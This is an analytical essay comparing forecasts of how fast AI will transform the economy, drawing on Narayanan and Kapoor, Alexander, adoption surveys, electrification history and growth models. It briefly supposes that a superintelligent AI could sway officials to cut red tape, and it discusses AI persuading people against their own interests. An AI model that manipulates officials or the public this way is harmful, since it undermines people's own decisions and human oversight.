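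Several of these premises combine a prediction with a recommendation. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. A reader can agree with the recommendation and still doubt the prediction, since societies often allow things they shouldn't.

### Alexander on bold adopters

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who helped write AI 2027, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks they study the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted.

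Alexander's main example is the sepsis tool. A hospital that wanted it had to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. Anyone can use a general tool like a chatbot without those steps, so it can spread through a profession before its institutions decide whether to adopt it. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask what they have missed. Some patients skip the doctor and ask the chatbot.

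This is strong evidence against the premise that safety concerns keep AI out of consequential work. Checking a treatment plan is consequential, and doctors began using AI for it without waiting for a regulator. It is weaker evidence about how fast medicine will change. A doctor who consults a chatbot still sees the same patients in the same hospital under the same rules, so adaptation may be slow even though early adoption has been fast. To support a fast forecast, Alexander has to show either that individual use adds up to a transformation or that it makes institutions change sooner.

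He answers that most institutions don't matter much at first. In AI 2027, the important adopters are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and already use their latest models. If they can automate their own research, he argues, it doesn't matter if hospitals adopt AI later. Some offices will resist AI for as long as they can, just as some government archives resisted computers, but he thinks these offices have little influence.

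Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves out one of the three groups Alexander's case depends on, so the two sides are partly discussing different things. A forecast of slow change for society as a whole would need a separate argument that armed forces will also adopt AI slowly, or that their adoption will have little effect on everyone else.

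### Alexander on learning from less data

Alexander's other main reply concerns feedback from the real world. Like LeCun, he points out that teenagers learn to drive quickly, so the two decades that self-driving took can't be a fundamental limit. He thinks it took that long because AI needs far more data than people do, and he sees no reason to assume it always will. ChatGPT also has a few hundred million conversations a day, so a system that learned efficiently could find out a lot about people and organisations from them.

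He is right that the premise depends on how efficiently AI learns, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss at length. They mention that language models can already learn from a few examples within a conversation, but only for a limited set of tasks. They doubt that a single breakthrough would extend this to all tasks.

Better learning also wouldn't remove every delay. Suppose a researcher needs the results of ten five-year trials that have to run one after another, which would take 50 years. A system that could learn the same thing from two trials would need only ten years, but each trial would still take five years, however intelligent the system was. Better learning could therefore cut decades to years where the delay comes from needing many attempts, but Alexander's objection has less force where a single attempt takes a long time.

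### Whether self-improvement would remove the limits

The AI Futures Project says its main disagreement with the essay is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It expects this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that arguments about what AI can't do no longer apply. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mention recursive self-improvement.

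They replied that he had misidentified the points on which their view depends. They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they see the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI as external, and AI can't remove those by improving its own design. They declined to answer him point by point because they felt he had talked past them and expected that they would do the same to him.

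The answer works for some bottlenecks, since a better-designed model doesn't shorten a clinical trial or repeal a law. But "external" covers several kinds of obstacle, and the reasoning models show that a change of design can remove some of them. Alexander thinks a superintelligent system could get round the others by acting on the world, not just by redesigning itself. For example, it could influence officials to cut red tape. Whether it could depends on how much better than people AI can become at persuasion and at predicting what people will do.

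Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most real tasks, unlike chess, people with good tools are already close to the best possible performance, so AI has little room to do better. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

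### The forecasting test

They base the forecasting half on "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody can predict because of chance. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance given everything that anyone could know. A forecaster who gives it probability f can expect a score of

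0.7 × 0.3 + (f − 0.7)².

The first part is 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it. Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster would beat that person by less than 5%, so it is quite possible that a superhuman forecaster would do only slightly better.

Alexander accepts that every field has a ceiling on performance but sees no reason to put it at the level of today's best people. Someone who did that for forecasting in 1980 would have put the ceiling at the level of professional pundits. Researchers then found "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later developed ways to combine many people's forecasts that were more accurate than any individual's.

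Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they never meant that forecasting error is a fixed number, since better polls lower it and people can use AI to train and to gather information. They deny that forecasting resembles chess, where massive computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. This is clearer than the original claim but harder to refute, because a machine will rarely beat people by much if they may use the latest AI. The prediction is informative only as originally worded, with people limited to simple tools.

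By mid-2026 the best AI systems were close to matching professional human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes results from Metaculus, a site that runs forecasting tournaments. Ordinary models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but were well short of its professional forecasters. Companies get better results by adding software that guides a model through a long research process. Alexander estimated that the best of these systems would score about 31 points in July 2026, compared with 36 for the professionals, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would match the professionals in about six months. The estimate is rough because its allowance for the extra software was about nine months old.

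In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots answer the same fifty or so questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the US will attack Iran. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, that bot had dropped to fortieth. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two bots. With so much turnover, a single placing is weak evidence of skill. Alexander thinks the best people and the best bots are too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

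The Cup's questions suit the prediction, but its opponents do not, because Narayanan and Kapoor particularly emphasize teams and the Cup ranks individuals. A bot that won a season would show that AI can equal the best individuals, which they never ruled out. To refute them, a bot would have to beat a trained team equipped with simple tools by a clear margin over hundreds of questions. No result from mid-2026 comes close to that, so the prediction had not been refuted.

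It may soon be clear whether this prediction is right. If the bots kept gaining 0.9 points a month, they would reach about 53 by July 2028, 17 points above the professionals' present score. If people already do nearly as well as possible, the bots' scores should level off around 36. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

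Even if AI can't forecast more accurately than the best people, it could still change how companies and governments make decisions, because they could afford to ask it far more questions. Alexander asked one of these systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It read over 200 sources and answered 7% within five minutes, for $8. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so few organisations do it.

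### The persuasion test

The persuasion half of the prediction has held up less well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The opponents fit the prediction well, since debate champions and canvassers are trained persuaders, but what they were trying to achieve doesn't. People usually give up nothing when they change their opinion in a debate. A donation does cost money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why they wouldn't count it. When they discussed an earlier evaluation in which AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, they objected that people often donate voluntarily, so someone who gives to a good cause may be doing what they want. This objection appeared in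 the original essay, a year before the new result, so they didn't invent it to dismiss that result.

The prediction therefore still holds as they worded it, but their reason for it looks weaker. They expected AI to gain little over trained people because they thought people were already near the limit. AI's nearly threefold advantage in raising money suggests that professional canvassers were far below that limit. The limit could still be lower for harmful requests, because people resist those more, but showing this would require separate evidence.

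A proper test would have AI and trained people try to talk volunteers into something that plainly hurts them. Researchers could give each volunteer $20, explain clearly that a certain trade always loses money, and compare how often each persuader gets volunteers to accept it. The stakes would have to be small for ethical reasons, so people could still dispute whether the results apply to larger ones.

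The narrow wording matters less than it seems for the dispute about institutions. An AI system trying to get a permit approved would only have to make a better case than its opponents, not persuade the official to act against his or her own interests. The donation and debate results are closer to that situation than to fraud, so they give Alexander's argument about red tape some support. But they fall far short of showing that AI could reform a government department, where many people have to agree and each may have good reasons to refuse.

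### Harm may not wait for institutions

In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economic argument from their argument about misuse. Firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before AI raises their output, but attackers don't. The damage from misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society has prepared.

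Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks. They say the arguments for the two views barely overlap, so his position is coherent. For the same reason, the normal-technology thesis is not evidence that all of AI's effects will be gradual. A serious AI-assisted cyberattack could happen next year even if every premise about slow adoption by firms were true.

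### What would count against the thesis

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. They did not count a weak model as evidence for their view, and they added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

This is consistent up to a point, because an observation counts against a theory only if the theory made it less likely. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

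Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Narayanan and Kapoor have a 60% chance of being wrong if self-improvement happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If self-improvement is 10% likely, they have a 15% chance of being wrong (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If a breakthrough raises the chance of self-improvement to 40%, their chance of being wrong doubles to 30%. A breakthrough in automating AI research should therefore make a reader doubt the thesis more, while a better chatbot may give them no reason to change their view.

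Their later work gives self-improvement much more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan says the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

In a comment on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI carries out, Narayanan said he expects that even full automation of tasks would bring no sudden change in most office jobs. In his view, people can hand AI anything they understand well enough to specify, but they would remain a bottleneck because they would still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He welcomes that bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he says that control could break down under "full RSI",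 a closed loop with no people in it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, STABL, in November. The first item on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities do. But in 2025 they said they hadn't discussed self-improvement much because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence, and a year later they were planning regular tests for it. Others have changed position more. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

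STABL's other plans create a problem for the forecast of "decades". Kapoor and his colleagues want to know whether drug testing could be faster and how to reform the institutions that slow down useful technology. If people can remove a bottleneck, how long it has lasted is a weaker guide to how long it will last. Widespread reform of this kind would be a success for their advice, but it would also make their forecast less likely to come true.

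### The joint statement

The joint statement with the AI 2027 team, which Asterisk published in November 2025, helps show what evidence can distinguish the two views. It came out of a workshop that July, where members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Much of the evidence that people argue about can't show which team is right. Both teams thought that AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6.2's score of 100% in November 2026 favours neither side, although it came early. Neither team would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, so that failure wouldn't favour either side. They also agreed that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 and that the world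 will look much the same at the start of that year.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. But the AI 2027 team thinks AI will more likely than not automate AI research and achieve superintelligence within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within that decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

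That is a real commitment, but it may come too late to help anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, which developers can't achieve in a laboratory alone, so a system that impressed everyone in tests would not count as strong AGI until it had proved itself in real use. The transformation would already be happening by the time both sides agreed that the thesis had failed.

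Earlier evidence would have to come from the later stages of the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs tests of AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They say their claims about non-technical barriers will then face a much harder test. If agents could handle most legal work and law firms still looked the same ten years later, that would be good evidence for the normal-technology view. If the firms reorganised within three years, and hospitals and government offices soon followed, that would be strong evidence against it, well before anyone agreed on whether strong AGI had arrived.

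## The comparison with electricity and the record of AI adoption

Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as his precedent for slow change inside organisations. Electric motors clearly worked, but about forty years passed before they raised productivity much. Surveys show that people took up chatbots faster than they had taken up computers, but they measure use rather than productivity, so both records could be a fair guide to what happens next.

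### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which had so far done little for measured productivity, with electric power a century earlier. Edison's first central power stations date from 1881, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

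| Year | Electric share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the acceleration.

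Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electric motors replaced. A steam factory usually had one engine, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. Machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, regardless of the order of the steps in the work.

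The first owners to electrify took out the engine, put in a motor and kept the shafts. That gained them little. Even a better arrangement, with a separate motor for each group of machines, typically cut coal use by only 20% to 25%, and fuel made up between 0.5% and 3% of production costs. The saving on total costs was therefore somewhere between

0.20 × 0.005 = 0.1% and 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.75%.

The large gains came from putting a motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes and shut down one department without stopping the others. They could also build lighter, single-storey buildings, since the roof no longer had to support the shafts. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers, though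 owners who regretted the expense may have been less likely to report. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

By 1904 most observers expected that individual motors would come to drive nearly all large tools, but the surge in productivity was still 15 years away. David's main explanation is that the old plants still worked, so scrapping them wasn't profitable. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes a second reason from David's paper. People had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, which meant training architects and engineers in the new approach.

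Electrification also depended on changes in motors, power prices and wages. Early motors were small, and in 1891 a large plant still ran more cheaply on steam. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour scarce, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour. Part of the forty years was therefore the time electricity took to become good and cheap, and people who count the whole period as diffusion delay overstate that delay.

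### Adoption lags since 1820

Electricity is only one case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones and the internet, took to reach 166 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after it was invented. The 2008 version of the paper gives a median of 35 years and finds that the delay was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. PCs and the internet reached half the countries in under 15 years.

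The 45-year average lag is a bad forecast for AI in the United States. The average includes many poor countries, whereas the US was usually among the first to adopt. It also covers only the time until a technology arrives in a country, which was almost zero for chatbots, and leaves out the time firms take to reorganise around it. Nor can we simply extend the trend of lags shortening by 4.3 years per decade, since a 45-year lag would then vanish in about a century.

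Later work separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) covers 31 technologies and finds that the lag before arrival fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Developing countries still use the technologies only about half as intensively as advanced countries do. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) found that poor countries had been catching up on arrival while falling further behind on intensity of use. Faster arrival is well established, but intensive use may not speed up to match.

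### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a valuable technology can make productivity look worse at first. Firms have to put time and money into training, new procedures and reorganisation. National statistics count these inputs but mostly leave out the know-how they produce.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning how the work is done. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity drops by 10%. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production, and the 100 workers now make 130 units a day. Measured productivity is then 44% above its low point but only 30% above where it started. On a graph, the dip and the climb look like a letter J.

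The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of flat productivity. But it can also be used to excuse a useless technology, which would produce flat years too, so anyone who relies on it should be able to show that firms are paying for reorganisation. The length of the dip isn't part of the theory, and a forecaster who expects it to last decades has taken that figure from electricity or computing.

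### What has to carry over from electricity to AI

David warned in *Computer And Dynamo* that his comparison of computers with electricity would have many limitations if read very literally. Using it to forecast AI requires four further assumptions, and some are better supported than others.

| Assumption | Today's AI | Far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI belongs with electricity and computers | Reasonable | Doubtful if it can do most of the work of the people adopting it |
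| People must do the reorganising | Mostly true | May fail |
| Firms must install new equipment | Mostly false in offices, true in factories | Still true for physical work |
| The technology doesn't help with its own adoption | Already partly false | Fails |

The assumption about equipment affects the timing most. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, owners replace 2.5% each year and take 20 years to replace half. Office workers, by contrast, can use a chatbot on the computers they already have. David's main cause of delay is therefore largely absent from office work, but it still applies where AI needs robots or new machinery.

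The comparison holds up best today for reorganising work, because someone still has to decide which tasks to hand over, who checks the results and what happens to the staff who used to do them. But unlike a motor, a chatbot can already help with its own adoption by explaining how to use it and writing the code that connects it to a company's files. A much better system could also design the new procedures and train the staff, though managers would still have to agree, and some of them would lose by the change. Forecasts of slow adoption for very capable AI therefore need evidence that getting agreement alone takes decades. Factory electrification provides very little, because the delay from waiting for old buildings to wear out was never separated from the delay in getting agreement.

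### How many people use AI, and for how long

The most useful US data come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who added questions on generative AI in August 2024. Each round covers about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 from an online panel that pays its members. Such panels might attract people who like technology, but the survey's figures for ChatGPT use closely match those from a survey that recruited people by postal address.

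| When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Have you used generative AI? | Nearly 40% |
| August 2024 | Employed people: do you use it at work? | 28% |
| Late 2024 | Do you use generative AI? | 45% |
| Late 2024 | Employed people: did you use it for work in the past week? | 27% |
| Late 2024 | Employed people: did you use it every workday? | 10% |

(The questions are paraphrased. The August figures are from the Harvard Gazette (2024) and the others from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.)

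By comparison, 20% of people used the internet two years after it became a mass-market product, and 20% used a PC after three years. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but the published version concludes that AI spread faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a count of users doesn't show how little most of them use AI. The 40% translated into only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the working time in which people use it. They also point out that a PC was expensive and a chatbot can be free, so buying a PC showed much more commitment than using a chatbot does.

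The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It suggests looking instead at how much people are willing to pay for AI, which it says is also growing at a historic pace. It doesn't think it matters if AI spreads quickly only because it is cheap.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 40% and 20% aren't comparable as measures of economic effect, and hours of use are a better basis for estimating productivity. But AI's low price is a lasting feature of the technology, so it is a poor reason to expect later adoption to be as slow as the PC's.

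More recent figures also show wide but light use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts adoption at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users reported using the tools every week, but only about a quarter used them every day, or perhaps 16% of the population. In two of the surveys, use at work was still rising towards 50%, while in a third it fell.

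In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also studied which tasks people use AI for at work. In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks for his or her occupation. Workers marked the tasks they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used AI. The team describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". It exceeded 20% in four in five occupations but 70% in only one in six, and it did not exceed 70% for any single task.

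They found that people doing almost the same work differed widely in how much they used AI. Such differences would be unlikely if AI were useless for the work, since hardly anyone would use it, or if it were easy to use and clearly worthwhile, since nearly everyone would. Practice may explain part of the variation. Experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and people whose jobs included one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. If so, people would keep finding more uses for AI even if the models stopped improving. However, people who like AI may also start earlier and use it more, and the correlation alone can't separate the two explanations.

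The same data cast doubt on forecasts of adoption based on what AI can technically do. Ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI, like the ones behind Acemoglu's estimate, accounted for 5% to 53% of the differences in use, depending on the rating. Clerical jobs scored high on exposure but relatively low on use, and Bick and colleagues suspect that compliance and privacy rules are part of the reason.

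Executives don't expect much change in the number of firms using AI. In surveys across seven countries between May and July 2026, a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Firms in most of the countries predicted a fall in their use of generative AI. This slightly supports predictions of gradual adoption, but the number of firms using AI can barely rise once most of them have started, and it wouldn't change if a firm went from drafting emails with AI to running its accounts department with it.

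### Much more code, slightly more software

Individuals can adopt AI quickly while organisations gain from it slowly, as in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

One simple explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. People also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

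0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, so a team can make 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to match the result, and more activity isn't the same as faster work, so this is only an illustration. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little.

A company in this position resembles the factory that bought an electric motor but kept its shafts. The company's programmers work differently, but its meetings, approvals and release schedule haven't changed. It could gain more by changing those too, though nobody knows yet how much.

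Firms that start with AI don't have old procedures to replace. There were similar firms during electrification. Devine reports that in the 1890s a nut and bolt maker near Niagara Falls and a bicycle-wheel company in Connecticut were building plants around electric power, long before most existing factories changed over. If new firms are much more productive, the economy doesn't have to wait for old ones to reorganise, because customers can switch to the new ones.

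How long that takes depends on how fast the new firms grow. A new kind of firm that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year has 64% after six years. If its share grows by 30% a year instead, it needs 15 years to reach half. Software companies sometimes manage the faster pace. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, was claiming a million daily users by mid-2025. But Cursor didn't need a factory or a professional licence, and it hardly had to persuade cautious buyers, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Most of its users also worked for ordinary companies with ordinary approval processes.

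### Radiology after Hinton's deadline

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan uses this as a warning in his slides. Official projections show the profession growing for decades, and he says this doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability that radiologists have and AI lacks. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

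Rules and liability are another part of the explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including software for reading scans. A doctor who signs a report can be held responsible for a missed tumour. Bick and colleagues suggest that responsibility or liability may limit AI use in work that involves care or safety, but they don't test this.

A requirement for human review limits how much time AI can save, however good the software is. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan and six to check a report drafted by AI. The hospital saves 40% of the reading time. Even if the software becomes perfect, the saving stays at 40%, because the check still takes six minutes. Better AI shortens the work further only if doctors check less carefully or the rule changes.

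Lawyers, like doctors, use AI even though they can be held liable for mistakes. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, even though some lawyers had embarrassed themselves by citing cases that a chatbot invented.

Politics largely determines how long a requirement for human review delays automation. Factory owners kept their steam-powered factories until they wore out, but a rule about who may sign a report can last fifty years or be repealed in one vote. Anyone who expects regulated professions to hold AI back until the 2040s has to explain why voters, insurers and professional bodies would keep such rules once the software was clearly safer than the people checking it. They might well keep the rules, because the people who write them often belong to the profession.

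## Limits set by the physical world and by tasks AI cannot yet do

If a doctor must check every AI report, a hospital can save only so much time, however good the AI becomes. The Stanford economist Charles Jones extends this reasoning to the whole economy. He calls a task a weak link if it limits total output no matter how well people or machines do everything else. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

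Jones expects AI to keep improving quickly. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

### What free work is worth

How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another.

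Suppose σ is 0.5. Let a be the share of spending that goes to tasks AI will take over, X the output of those tasks and Z the output of all the others, with both outputs starting at 1. Total output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/X + (1 − a)/Z.

If AI makes X unlimited, the term a/X disappears. With Z still at 1,

Y = 1/(1 − a).

Output doubles if half of all spending goes to tasks that become free, and rises tenfold if 90% does. The same arithmetic applied to the software team that could write code faster but not review it faster.

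For other values of σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the formula

Y = (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Spending on tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of US GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (roughly all work done on a computer) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
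| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The formula limits how much the economy can gain from a given amount of automation, but it doesn't specify when that automation will happen. Some of the limits are very high. To use the formula to predict slow change, a forecaster has to show that σ is low and that a will stay well below 1 for decades.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the average in one survey of studies on how easily machines substitute for labour, and cite other estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the true σ should be lower than such estimates, because the estimates also include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and conclude that the gain would be very large even if 10% of tasks could not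 be automated.

Spending on computers supports a low value for how easily computing can replace other inputs. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If replacing other inputs were easy, that share should have risen. But these figures mostly predate the boom in AI data centres, and they come from an economy in which people did the work that computers didn't. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, also uses a single constant for ease of replacement, but acknowledges that the real pattern is probably more complex and will change over time.

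The formula also holds Z at its present level, which assumes that people displaced by AI do no other work. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, a σ of 0.5 would give 1/(1 − a)², which is fourfold when a is half of spending and a hundredfold when it is 90%. The true figure is probably between these two cases, because many displaced workers would be less productive in the remaining tasks, as an accountant might be in electrical work.

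### Whether the share stays fixed

The best evidence that *a* will rise comes from Jones and Tonetti's history of US business. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Improvements in machines for tasks already automated would have been held back by the weak links. The estimate depends on ChatGPT's judgement of when machines took over each task, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, their method can no longer show that automation mattered much.

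The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect *a* to rise. In this model, machines improve with data. When tasks complement each other, investment goes to the tasks with the least data, and machines keep taking over new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti project growth using a model in which machines take over research as well as production. If machines improve at the rate they have across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The weak-link effect is equally strong in both cases, so the rate of machine improvement explains the difference between the slow forecast and the fairly fast one.

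Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees on this point, responding to a version in which the fastest case reached 13% growth by 2040. He expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

### If machines can do everything

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. They assume that people get better at such tasks by 0.5% a year. If even 5% of tasks need people forever, growth in their model eventually slows to that rate. This limit disappears if machines can do those tasks too.

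*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and considers two possibilities. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, but if human ability has an upper limit, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) describes one future in which displaced workers move into more productive jobs, another in which AGI arrives within 20 years and a third in which it arrives within five. Korinek gave each more than a 10% chance.

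A fully automated economy would still have to build its machines. Their number grows at a rate of

share of output invested × output per unit of capital − wear.

With the figures Jones and Tonetti use for today's economy, that is 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If each machine produced three times as much, growth would be 19%. Full automation therefore leads to very fast growth only if the machines also get much better or society invests far more of what they produce. Korinek and Suh add that resources nobody can reproduce, such as land, could still hold growth back.

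### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to forecast US growth under different assumptions about AI. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario also requires AI to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

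| Group | Yearly growth 2045–49, overall forecast | With rapid AI progress | 80% range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| 52 AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| 38 superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |

(The figures are medians, and not everyone answered every question.)

The economists' numbers imply that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. The weak-link formula gives the same gain if the goods and services that make up a fifth of all spending became free, assuming σ is 0.5, or about 40% of all spending if σ is 0.3. That gain seems small for a world in which machines have been better than people at most tasks for twenty years.

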